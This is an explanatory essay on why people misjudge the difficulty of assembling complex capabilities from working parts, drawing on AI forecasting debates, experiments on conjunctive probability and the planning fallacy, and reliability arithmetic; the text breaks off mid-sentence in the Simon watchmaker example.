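# Intuitions About How Hard It Is to Assemble Complex Capabilities from Simple Parts

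## What does it mean to underestimate the work of putting parts together?

Intuitions about assembly are quick judgements, based on what people know of the parts, about how long it will take to get a whole system working. An engineer makes one when she guesses the date of a new aircraft's first flight, and so does anyone who says that human-level artificial intelligence is imminent or a century away. Since at least the 1960s, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether these judgements tend to err in one direction.

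A dinner party shows the problem on a small scale. The cook has made the roast, the potatoes and the cheese soufflé well many times, but tonight all three need the same oven. The roast needs 160 degrees and the soufflé 200, nobody may open the door while the soufflé rises, and the guests expect everything hot at eight o'clock. Even with sound recipes and all the ingredients, the cook still has to work out how to get the three dishes ready together.

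Each dish is a component, a part or ability that already works when tested alone. Integration is the work of making components work together in one system, which here means scheduling the dishes in one oven. A complex capability is an ability that needs many components to work together, such as driving a car or carrying out a research project.

Serving the dinner is also a conjunctive event, an outcome that happens only if several things all happen. If each of the three dishes has a 0.9 chance of coming out right, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three come out right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Adding parts makes a conjunctive event less likely. A disjunctive event happens if at least one of several things happens, so adding routes makes it more likely. Feeding the guests somehow is disjunctive, since the cook can also borrow the neighbour's oven or order a takeaway.

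One claim about intuition is that people who see that the parts work expect the whole too soon, because the work of integrating them isn't visible until somebody starts it. A rival claim is that people expect the whole too late when they cannot picture how the parts would combine. On this view, they mistake the limits of their own imagination for an obstacle in the world and forget that the builders need only one route that works. Both claims can be true, of different people or of one person on different subjects. But they call for opposite corrections to a forecast, so it matters which error is more common.

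### The first-step fallacy

The best-known version of the "too near" claim in AI comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel argued that the distance from not doing a task at all to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it correctly. People who see a computer do badly what it could not do at all a year earlier tend to assume that it only needs more time to get it right. He called this the fallacy of the first step.

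Bar-Hillel gave a reason why the second distance should be longer in a 1960 report on machine translation, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In the first year of research, he wrote, researchers readily solved a large number of problems, and many came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the share of problems solved overstates the share of work done, so a team that has solved ninety problems out of a hundred may still have most of its work ahead.

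In October 1967 Bar-Hillel was due to explain the fallacy at a symposium. He planned to use chess as his example, arguing that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well won't necessarily play the rest of the game well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same audience that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program as good as a talented player with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program. According to Forbes, it gave the standard replies within about a second until the tenth move, when Bar-Hillel deliberately played a move experts would not recommend. The program then ran for about a minute and a half and made a blunder that all but lost it the game.

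One game is weak evidence, but it illustrates the reasoning behind the charge. The program took its good opening moves from a store of known moves, so they showed almost nothing about how well it would play without the store. The example was a much worse guide to the future of computer chess, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later.

The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied, with an image that stuck, that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could report progress on a journey to the moon. He asked whether AI was on a continuum, where each gain takes more effort than the last (as when one pushes a body towards the speed of light), or faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree, who gets closer to the moon with every branch until the tree ends. In *What Computers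 Can't Do* (1972), he answered that the areas of intelligent behaviour are discontinuous and that the boundary was near.

In a later version of the comparison, the climber is a monkey. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) credits that version to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy first among four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. She describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone hailed as a step towards something much larger.

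Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2012 with a tighter formulation. He wrote that first-step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built in, but a person who climbs a hill has no assurance that he will reach the sky by carrying on. This seems right, but Dreyfus also said there was no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. The fallacy doesn't support that much stronger claim, because even if early success doesn't show that a path exists, that gives no reason to think there is none.

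Bar-Hillel's own examples later bore this out, since the goals were reachable but the early successes were no measure of how near they were. Mitchell lists chess and translation between hundreds of languages among the things that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Machines eventually succeeded in both fields where he had diagnosed the fallacy, but decades late, and translation was achieved with neural networks rather than by perfecting the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s. Dreyfus ends *What Computers Can't Do* with a similar example, remarking that people did eventually get gold from lead, three hundred years after the alchemists, once they had given up working at the alchemists' level and understood the nuclear one.

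Dreyfus's opponents thought that the critics were making the reverse mistake of overestimating the work. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), Marvin Minsky attacked the "widespread superstition" that nobody can write a program to do something without an extremely clear idea of it beforehand. If Minsky was right, a person's inability to say how the parts will fit is weak evidence that they won't, because programmers find out a great deal by building. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, ridiculed the argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now play. Similarly, in her mid-2021 paper, Mitchell counted conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected, and ChatGPT came out in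 November 2022.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Feigenbaum and Feldman also wrote in 1963 that there was no reason at all to suppose that computers would never reach human intelligence, because nobody had offered any evidence, argument or theorem that demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle. *What Computers Can't Do* quotes the passage as the bluntest statement of the view Dreyfus opposed. People still argue this way after Dreyfus's death, expecting success because no obstacle is known.

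Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, describes the current version in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Benson-Tilsen means something more demanding, a system that affects the world as much as humanity does and, like humanity, does so by working out how to work things out. He often meets people who think researchers have removed the blockers that once stood between existing systems and AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. He calls this the "no blockers" intuition. A similar intuition is "we just need X", the idea that once researchers have X, it will combine with what they already have to produce AGI. Suggestions he has heard for X include memory, self-play, continual learning and AIs that do AI research.

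He replies that a bridge holds weight because somebody did the engineering, not just because nothing prevents it from holding weight. He grants that machine learning weakens the point somewhat, since developers clearly can build systems that perform a task without understanding how the systems do it. But he denies that this carries over to a system that keeps gaining abilities without limit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave him a counterexample. Things that grow do tend to succeed as long as nothing blocks them. Animal breeders have changed dogs and cattle enormously just by choosing which ones to mate, while understanding almost nothing about what goes on inside the animals.

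Benson-Tilsen accepts the example but denies that it applies to AI. Breeders select from genetic material that was already highly optimised, so they can find useful variants whatever trait they select for. On his account, AI developers instead tinker with circuits that training builds from scratch. He says he would expect AGI substantially sooner if they were remixing and mutating emulations of whole human brains. He gives the same kind of explanation for other cases where things "just work". A designer who has made many similar gadgets has the experience to fill in the details, so she can reasonably assume that the next one will work unless she spots a clear fault, but nobody has that kind of experience with AGI.

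Whether this answer succeeds depends on what counts as the pool. Language models learn from a huge stock of human writing, which took a great deal of human thought to produce, and Benson-Tilsen himself says that a model's concepts are mostly "in the data". Kokotajlo's side could take that as conceding that a store of optimised material exists and that training draws on it. Benson-Tilsen would say that the text supplies finished concepts but very little of the capacity that produced them, and that a trained model's concepts, unlike a person's, do not grow or get reworked to fit new contexts. The two sides disagree about what training extracts from text, and analogies with bridges or cattle can't settle that.

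He also objects to "we just need X" because having an instance of X is different from having X in its full strength, and most instances of a category are not its most powerful ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against copies of itself, and this self-play yields endless data of gradually rising difficulty. But the self-play in evolution, or in a child's games, is far richer than an agent playing a board game against its double. Using the same word for both makes it look as though researchers already have the component that made evolution so productive.

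Another argument is that so many people are trying to build AGI that somebody will succeed unless some strong blocker stops them all. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is roughly true of crowds in a market, but that it doesn't show the necessary understanding already exists. Using the argument that way mistakenly counts discoveries that other people have yet to make as already made.

Benson-Tilsen continued the argument in a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, another AI researcher, titled *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He suggests there that people who expect AGI soon observe that AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, perhaps admit that the systems do much worse on truly novel ones, and conclude that current research will soon handle those too. He asks what premise justifies this induction, which restates Bar-Hillel's complaint as a question.

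Demski first argued that, because the writing of OpenAI's models had improved from roughly elementary-school level in 2018 to undergraduate level in 2023, it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn mostly from text that humans wrote, so a halt somewhere in the human range would be no coincidence. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. He then made the better argument that developers had twice changed their methods when the old method had a ceiling, first by training on human judgements of a model's answers and then by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected more such changes.

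Mateusz, who attended a live debate between the two, objected that this was a game of whack-a-mole. He said Demski could propose a fix for every shortcoming anyone named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that capability research is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". A failed attempt takes some time and money, and then the researchers try again. He added that AI doesn't need to overcome every weakness, only those that keep it from speeding up AI research.

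Retries are probably the "too far" side's best argument. All the parts of a complex capability must work together, but if builders can attempt each obstacle any number of times, they need to overcome it only once. The argument is weaker on dates, because retries help only if each attempt has a real chance of success, and even many retries don't show whether overcoming the last obstacle will take four years or fifty. Demski gave about a 50% chance to a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen had guessed a median of about 2075 for AGI, though he had little faith in his own numbers.

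### What would count as a bias

Forecasters who miss by ten years, half of them too early and half too late, are inaccurate without being biased. A systematic bias means errors that lean one way across many cases, measured against what actually happened. Anecdotes can't establish one, because whoever tells them has chosen them. Bar-Hillel liked to collect unfulfilled prophecies, and Papert gave his attack on Dreyfus the subtitle "A Budget of Fallacies". A reader could go through both collections without learning how often forecasts of either kind come out right. (Bar-Hillel was not immune himself. In 1959, having quoted a failed two-year forecast for a machine that reads printed pages, he passed on an estimate of five years, and Dreyfus noted in 1965 that the five years had gone by too.)

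A fair test needs forecasts gathered without regard to how they turned out, and outcomes that both sides would score the same way. Agreeing on the score can be the hard part. When a commenter pressed Benson-Tilsen for something AI would not do soon, one of his answers was to match the language models of the day with 300 times less training data. He immediately anticipated that someone could technically do this by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, which he thought would prove nothing.

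The test also has to separate the difficulty of assembly from other causes of delay. A project can run late because it ran out of money or because a component never worked, and neither would show that anyone underestimated the work of assembly. The informative cases are those in which the components already worked at the time of the forecast.

Wrong forecasts are also easier to catch when they set a deadline. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and by the end of 1967 he was clearly wrong. In 1963 the machine-translation researcher Anthony Oettinger wrote that "in the foreseeable future" print readers would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. That was wrong too, but nobody can say in which year it became wrong. A tally of failed forecasts will therefore tend to include more errors like Simon's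 than like Oettinger's, even if the two kinds are equally common.

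## Do people overrate the chance that many parts will all work?

Games of chance make a cleaner test than forecasts of technology, because every part has a known chance of success and anyone can calculate the right answer. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose one gamble from each of several pairs, in which one gamble depended on a single event and the other on a series of such events.

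In the simple bet, a player won by drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and half white, a chance of 0.50. In the conjunctive bet, the bag was 90% red, and the player had to draw red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48. In the disjunctive bet, the bag was 10% red, and the player won by drawing red at least once in seven tries. The chance of missing every time is again about 0.48, so the chance of winning is about 0.52.

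Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that a significant majority preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and that people also preferred the simple bet to the disjunctive one. Both preferences were mistakes, but each lowered the chance of winning by only about two percentage points. Choices like these show whether people overestimate or underestimate the odds, but they don't measure the size of the error.

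Losing the disjunctive bet means drawing white seven times from a bag that is 90% white, which is exactly as likely as winning the conjunctive bet. So anyone who thinks seven reds in a row are more likely than not should also think the disjunctive bet is more likely to lose than win. Overrating the chance that everything goes right is logically the same mistake as underrating the chance that at least one thing goes right. A forecaster who makes this mistake will be too hopeful about a machine that needs all its parts to work, and too pessimistic about a goal that any one of several designs would achieve.

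### Why estimates stay too close to the parts

Tversky and Kahneman explained both preferences by anchoring, the tendency to start an estimate from some number at hand and adjust it too little. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the number was arbitrary.

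The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, which gives smaller results in the first few steps, and their median guess was 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied a few numbers and extrapolated, but they adjusted far too little for the remaining multiplications.

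In the marble bets, people start from the chance of success on one draw and adjust it too little. For the bet that needs all seven draws to succeed, they start at 0.9 and end too high, while for the disjunctive bet they start at 0.1 and end too low.

Tversky and Kahneman thought this mattered most in planning. Developing a new product is typically conjunctive, since each of a series of steps has to succeed. Even if each step is very likely to succeed, the whole project may not be. Twenty independent steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, have only about a 0.36 chance of all succeeding. Planners who anchor on the chance that a single step succeeds will be too confident that the product will be finished, or finished on time. A nuclear reactor or a human body fails if any essential component fails, so its failure is a disjunctive event. People who anchor on the small chance that one component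 fails will underestimate the chance that the whole system fails.

Both of these examples warn against optimism, because Tversky and Kahneman discussed disjunctions as risks. But the explanation applies equally when the disjunctive event is welcome. Suppose that five research teams follow independent routes to the same goal, and each has a 0.2 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.67. Someone who concludes that the goal is far off because each route looks unpromising has anchored on 0.2. If the routes are not independent, for example because all five depend on the same missing material, the chance may be hardly better than 0.2.

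A rival explanation is that people combine the chances by the wrong rule, averaging them when they should multiply. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version in which the smaller chance counts for more:

estimate = β × (smaller chance) + (1 − β) × (larger chance)

They set β, the weight on the smaller chance, at 0.8, a value that had fitted people's answers in earlier work. If one part has a 0.5 chance of working and another has 0.8, multiplying gives 0.40 and the weighted average gives 0.56. An average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so anyone who uses this rule will rate the two parts together as at least as likely to work as the worse part alone. They can't be that likely to both work unless the better part is certain to work whenever the worse one does.

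In the first experiment, 29 students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and of drawing given kinds from two boxes at once. Most had taken a statistics course, and all could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, their estimates were 0.03 too high for single boxes and 0.18 too high for pairs. After a second round of watching, they ranked the pairs more accurately, but their average overestimate for pairs fell only to 0.17.

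This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone who judges technologies. Learning more about the parts did not make the students less optimistic about the parts working together. If the same holds for engineers, knowing a component thoroughly does not make them less likely to overrate the chance that the whole system will work.

The averaging rule fitted 14 of the 19 students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse in the first round, and 13 of 21 in the second. In a second experiment with 41 students, Nilsson and colleagues let half of them see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for those who relied on memory. Averaging fitted better than multiplying for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates.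 Much of the error therefore seems to come from the effort of holding several numbers in mind, since seeing the estimates reduced it by more than half.

Averaging can also make a project seem more likely to succeed when its planners add a necessary step, even though the extra step lowers the true chance. Suppose a project depends on one doubtful step with a chance of 0.3. If its planners add a second necessary step with a chance of 0.9, the true chance falls to 0.27, but a person who averages in this way will put it at 0.42. A proposal that lists a dozen working components and one that nobody has built may benefit in the same way, since the dozen high probabilities pull up the average.

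Noise could also explain these errors. People make random errors when they estimate, and since chances can't go below 0 or above 1, random errors tend to pull estimates towards the middle of the scale. Conjunctive events are usually unlikely and disjunctive ones usually likely, so noise alone could make people overrate the first and underrate the second. If so, the students who answered least consistently should have made the most errors. Nilsson and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two, though a sample of fewer than thirty people is too small to rule one out with much confidence. In their second experiment, the students who rated a pair above one of its members more than 90% of the time were the most consistent of all, so they seem to have reliably applied a wrong rule. Maya Bar-Hillel's results are also hard to explain by noise. The chances of winning her three bets were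 all so close to one half that a pull towards the middle would have left people nearly indifferent between them, and would not have led most people to the same wrong choice.

Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose another procedure in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*. They suggest that most people estimate the chance that two things will both happen by starting from the probability of the less likely one and adjusting it up or down more or less at random. To estimate the chance that at least one will happen, people start from the probability of the more likely one. The other event plays no obvious role in either case.

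Fisk and colleagues argue that judging a combination by its least likely part serves people well enough in daily life. In their example, a game of football after school needs both Denis, who turns up 20% of the time, and Peter, who turns up 85% of the time. If their visits are independent, the chance of a game is 0.17, and a child who thinks only about Denis will say 0.20. The shortcut is sensible for two events of very different likelihood. But a complex machine has many parts, and by the time it nears completion most of them are quite reliable. If seven independent parts each work with probability 0.9, someone who considers only the least reliable part will estimate 0.9, while the chance that all seven work is 0.48. The shortcut will therefore mislead people most when they judge machines with many reliable parts.

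The three procedures differ in detail, and the experiments don't show which one people use. For a forecaster, it matters more that all three give too little weight to the number of parts.

### Deadlines and lists of steps

Projects with deadlines are more like real assembly than marbles are. The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects did. According to *Backward planning*, people do this even when they realise that similar tasks took longer, and researchers have found it in personal, academic and paid work.

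Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their senior theses. The students' predictions averaged 33.9 days, with averages of 27.4 days if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their average worst-case prediction. Only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted.

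Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. When people predict their own work, they imagine step by step how it will go and pay little attention to how long similar work took them before. If they remember an earlier delay, they tend to attribute it to circumstances they think won't recur. Observers don't have this step-by-step story in mind, so they are less distracted from the person's past completion times.

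This suggests that people building a system should make the "too near" error more often than people watching them. But we can't tell from the thesis study how much of the delay came from integration. A student may finish late because the chapters don't fit together, or because she caught flu or preferred to do something else. Large construction projects also overrun, and it is similarly hard to tell how much of the overrun comes from integration.

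A more direct test is to ask people to list the steps before they estimate. If they are too optimistic because they overlook some of the work, making a list should remind them of it and lengthen their estimates. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tried this, which they called unpacking the task, in *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004). The tasks included getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who unpacked a task gave longer estimates, and the planning fallacy shrank. In her University of Waterloo thesis, Ester Moher connects this result with support theory, according to which people judge probability from the possibilities they have in mind, not from all those a description covers. "Prepare the food" covers washing the vegetables and finding the serving dishes, but people may not think of these steps without a prompt.

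Other attempts have been less successful. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) randomly assigned workers on Amazon's online task market to two surveys, one of which asked them to unpack a to-do list. Workers given that survey did unpack the list, but Huang found no reduction in the planning fallacy. A single survey of online workers is weak evidence against Kruger and Evans, but it is a reason to doubt that lists always help.

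A finding in a conference poster by Stephan Carney (2023) may explain some of the disagreement. Carney distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from uncertainty about something that one could in principle know. A driver's uncertainty about traffic on the way to the airport is mostly aleatory, while uncertainty about whether a proof has a gap is of the second kind. Carney found that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory. The finding is preliminary, and it is unclear from the poster whether the longer estimates match actual completion times any better. If the finding holds up, unpacking will have the least effect on time estimates for research and engineering projects whose main question is whether a method works at all.

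Another, simpler reason to expect lists to fall short where assembly is hard is that a list of steps is usually a list of components. A cook who writes down "roast, potatoes, soufflé" can still miss the conflict over the oven. Because that conflict isn't part of any single dish, it appears on the list only if the cook already suspects it and adds "fit everything into the oven" as an item. Unpacking a task can reveal forgotten parts much more easily than it can reveal how parts will interfere.

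Lists can also push people too far the other way. A longer estimate is an improvement only if the original was too short, and most people who make a list have no way to know whether it was. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of planners who imagine difficulties their expedition is not equipped to meet. If they picture many of these vividly, the expedition can seem exceedingly dangerous, even though the ease of imagining a disaster is a poor guide to its likelihood. However, if the real dangers are hard to conceive of, the planners may grossly underrate the risk.

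### Why familiar things look simple

People can also misjudge assembly because they think they know how something works when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They taught participants a rating scale that ran from having only a vague idea of a device to being able to give a full account of how it works. The participants used it to rate their understanding of a long list of things, including zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. They then had to write step-by-step explanations of how a few of these work, and rate their understanding again.

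Ratings fell after people tried to explain. Many found that they knew what a lock looked like, what it was for and what some of its parts were called, but couldn't say what happens inside when the key turns. Rozenblit and Keil then asked participants questions that required understanding the mechanism, and gave them an expert's description to compare with their own, collecting new ratings after each step.

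The illusion varied with the kind of knowledge, so it was not just general overconfidence. It was strong for devices and for natural phenomena such as the tides, which people understand by knowing how causes produce an effect. It was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and people judged their knowledge of procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, and of film plots fairly accurately. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that this is partly because people notice at once when they can't name a capital, but an explanation has many levels, and someone who knows the top one can easily mistake it for the whole explanation. They also found the illusion most robust for mechanisms that people can see. People can work out some of the explanation by looking at the parts, and they mistake what they work out for something they already knew.

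If visible parts make people feel that they understand how a thing works, then a technology whose components all exist should seem better understood, and so nearer completion, than it is. This goes beyond Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, which asked about existing devices. A person could overrate her understanding of a zip and still know that she couldn't design one in a month. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar pattern in vision. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it, so they underestimate distances in clear air and overestimate them in haze. If judgements of technology work similarly, familiar parts should make a goal look too near, and an obscure mechanism should make it look too far.

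A name can create the same feeling as a visible part. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott said that such a programmer had assumed what he needed to show, and suggested that he rename the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince himself that it understood anything. Mitchell makes the same point about tests of AI. By 2021, programs had beaten human scores on tests with names like "reading comprehension", but on many of these tests a program could score well by learning statistical shortcuts. A researcher who took the names at face value would have thought that a component was ready when only a narrow version of it was.

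The hardest components to count are those in our own minds because, as Minsky put it, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had worked on seeing and moving for so long that people are "so good that we make the difficult look easy", while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top.

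Forecasters misjudge difficulty because they measure it by their own effort. Mitchell cites Herbert Simon, who said that everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Anyone who believed this would leave perception off the list of components. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated how complex unconscious thought is.

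Moravec's paradox can push forecasts in either direction. People who judge by their own effort will expect walking through a crowd to be easy for machines and chess to be hard, so they will predict the first too early and the second too late. The paradox is also not a reliable guide by itself, because the amount of hidden complexity in an ability doesn't settle how hard the ability is to reproduce. Chatbots became fluent at conversation soon after Mitchell wrote. Programmers in Moravec's time had to write down what a program should do, so a skill people couldn't describe was a serious problem. It is a smaller problem when a program can learn from many examples of people using the skill.

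### From marbles to machines

A student who bets on marbles has no experience of the bet and nobody to correct her, so her mistakes may tell us little about the judgement of an engineer with twenty years in aircraft design. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, argue that much of the pessimism about human judgement comes from experiments of this kind. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Within seven years Tversky and Kahneman were arguing the opposite, and Lejarraga and Hertwig note that experimenters had changed their methods in between.

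They classified 604 experiments. In the older ones, 56% gave participants feedback that could improve their answers, 40% included practice, and the median number of responses per participant was 77.5. Of the 30 experiments in Tversky and Kahneman's founding papers, none gave feedback, 7% included practice, and the median number of responses was three. Later researchers mostly followed Tversky and Kahneman's approach. In studies of the conjunction fallacy, where people rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, most participants read a written description of a person and had no chance to learn.

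In the best-known example, from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman that Fisk and colleagues recount, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The vast majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Detailed scenarios of a technology's future may gain false credibility in the same way, since each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely.

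The method makes a large difference. Lejarraga and Hertwig report an experiment on combining evidence in which adults who read the statistics gave the right probability 18% of the time, while those who learned from a series of cases did so 79% of the time. The same pattern held for conjunctions. Charness, Karni and Levin repeated the Linda problem with small payments for right answers and let some people talk it over with others, and both changes sharply reduced errors. How an experimenter pays people can also matter. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, tested whether people treat a gamble with several stages as equal to a one-stage gamble with the same final odds. People who made a single choice for money did, but those who made many choices, knowing that only one picked at random would count, did not.

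However, neither money nor experience entirely removes the bias about compound events. The Basel students learned from experience rather than descriptions and earned more for accurate answers, but they still overrated the chance that both draws would come up as hoped. They had only watched marbles come out of single boxes, and nobody told them how often both draws succeeded. Someone who has tested every component of a new system but never seen the system run is in much the same position.

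Evidence about experts is mixed. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite physicians who had learned from their own patients how rare pneumonia was and relied heavily on that knowledge in their diagnoses. But in the 1983 work that Fisk and colleagues describe, experienced physicians judged combinations of symptoms more likely than the single symptoms they contained. Tversky and Kahneman also found that trained researchers avoid elementary mistakes but make similar ones when a problem is less transparent. Expertise seems to help when the expert has seen many outcomes of the kind she is judging. Someone making predictions about the first machine of its kind has no such outcomes to learn from, unlike an engineer who has put fifty bridges together, and may wait decades to learn whether she was right.

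The gambles also differ from projects in a way that favours the optimists. A gambler who draws a white marble can't draw again, whereas builders usually get the retries that Demski counted on. Suppose that each of seven parts has a 0.9 chance of working on any attempt, and that the builder may try each part twice, with independent results. The chance that all seven work rises from 0.48 to 0.93. Someone who preferred the conjunctive bet because it felt likely to succeed would be wrong about the marbles, but the same feeling would be right about a project with these rules. Lejarraga and Hertwig recall a similar objection from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who argued in 1981 that most research treats judgement as a single event, although people normally adjust as they go. People crossing a crowded square, for example, steer as they walk instead of planning a perfect path first.

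There is less evidence on disjunctive events, and the case that people are too pessimistic depends on it. Fisk and colleagues note that researchers have relatively neglected these events. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, studied one error people make about them. They gave people short descriptions of individuals and had them rank seven categories, some of which contained others. Ranking "Brazil" as more likely than "South America" is a mistake, because every Brazilian is South American. A forecaster could make the same mistake by finding one specific route to a goal more credible than the claim that some route exists.

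Groups tend to overrate conjunctions and underrate disjunctions, but a person who makes one of these errors doesn't necessarily make the other. For any two events, the gap between the chance of the less likely event and the chance of both must equal the gap between the chance of the more likely event and the chance of at least one. Fisk and colleagues found that these two gaps were unrelated in people's answers. So knowing that a forecaster is too confident about a system with many parts doesn't tell us how she will judge a problem with many possible solutions.

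## Why are some systems so much harder to assemble than others?

Suppose assembling a system takes n independent steps, each with probability p of success, and every step has to succeed. The probabilities multiply, as with the three dishes and the seven marbles, so the whole assembly succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
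| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A machine that needs 100 parts, each of which works 95% of the time, will work about once in 170 attempts, even though an engineer who tests the parts will think them nearly perfect. If she raises each part's success rate by less than five percentage points, to 99.9%, the machine will work nine times in ten.

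The improvement is easier to follow in the failure rate. When failures are rare, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures per attempt, n × (1 − p). For 100 steps that number is 5 when p is 0.95, and 0.1 when p is 0.999. Suppose engineers start with a failure rate of 5% per step and halve it every year. The success rate of the parts goes from 95% to 97.5%, 98.8%, 99.4% and 99.7%, while that of the whole goes from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. Someone who looks only at the parts would have expected a working machine at the start, and would then see progress slow down. Someone who looks only at the whole would write the project off in the first year and be astonished by the fourth. (Whether the success of AI systems on long tasks follows this formula is an empirical question.)

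### Repair, spares and shared causes

The formula assumes one attempt at each step and no backup. A second attempt nearly doubled the odds for a project with seven parts, and it helps far more in a long chain. If a builder has 100 steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, being able to repeat any failed step once raises her chance of completing the whole from 0.6% to 78%. That assumes she notices every failure. If she catches only four in five, her chance drops to 30%, because the faults she misses stay in the finished machine.

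Spare parts work the same way. If the designer installs two copies of every part and the machine needs only one of each pair, the chance of success is again 78%, as long as the copies fail independently. Often they don't. For example, two rubber seals of the same make will stiffen on the same cold morning. If one failure in five has a cause that disables both copies, each pair fails at least 1% of the time, and a machine with 100 pairs can't work more than about 37% of the time.

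People who overlook shared causes of failure overestimate how much backups help, and they underestimate how often a system that needs every part will work. If a machine needs 100 parts that all depend on one power supply, and the supply is down 5% of the time but nothing else ever fails, each part works 95% of the time and so does the machine. A forecaster who multiplied the 100 chances together would put the machine's chance of working at 0.6%.

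### The two watchmakers

Repairing a failure takes little work only if the rest of the assembly stays intact. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospers, while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

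Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. To finish an assembly, he needs an unbroken run of successful steps. If each step succeeds with probability q, the expected number of steps he will take before he completes a run of N is

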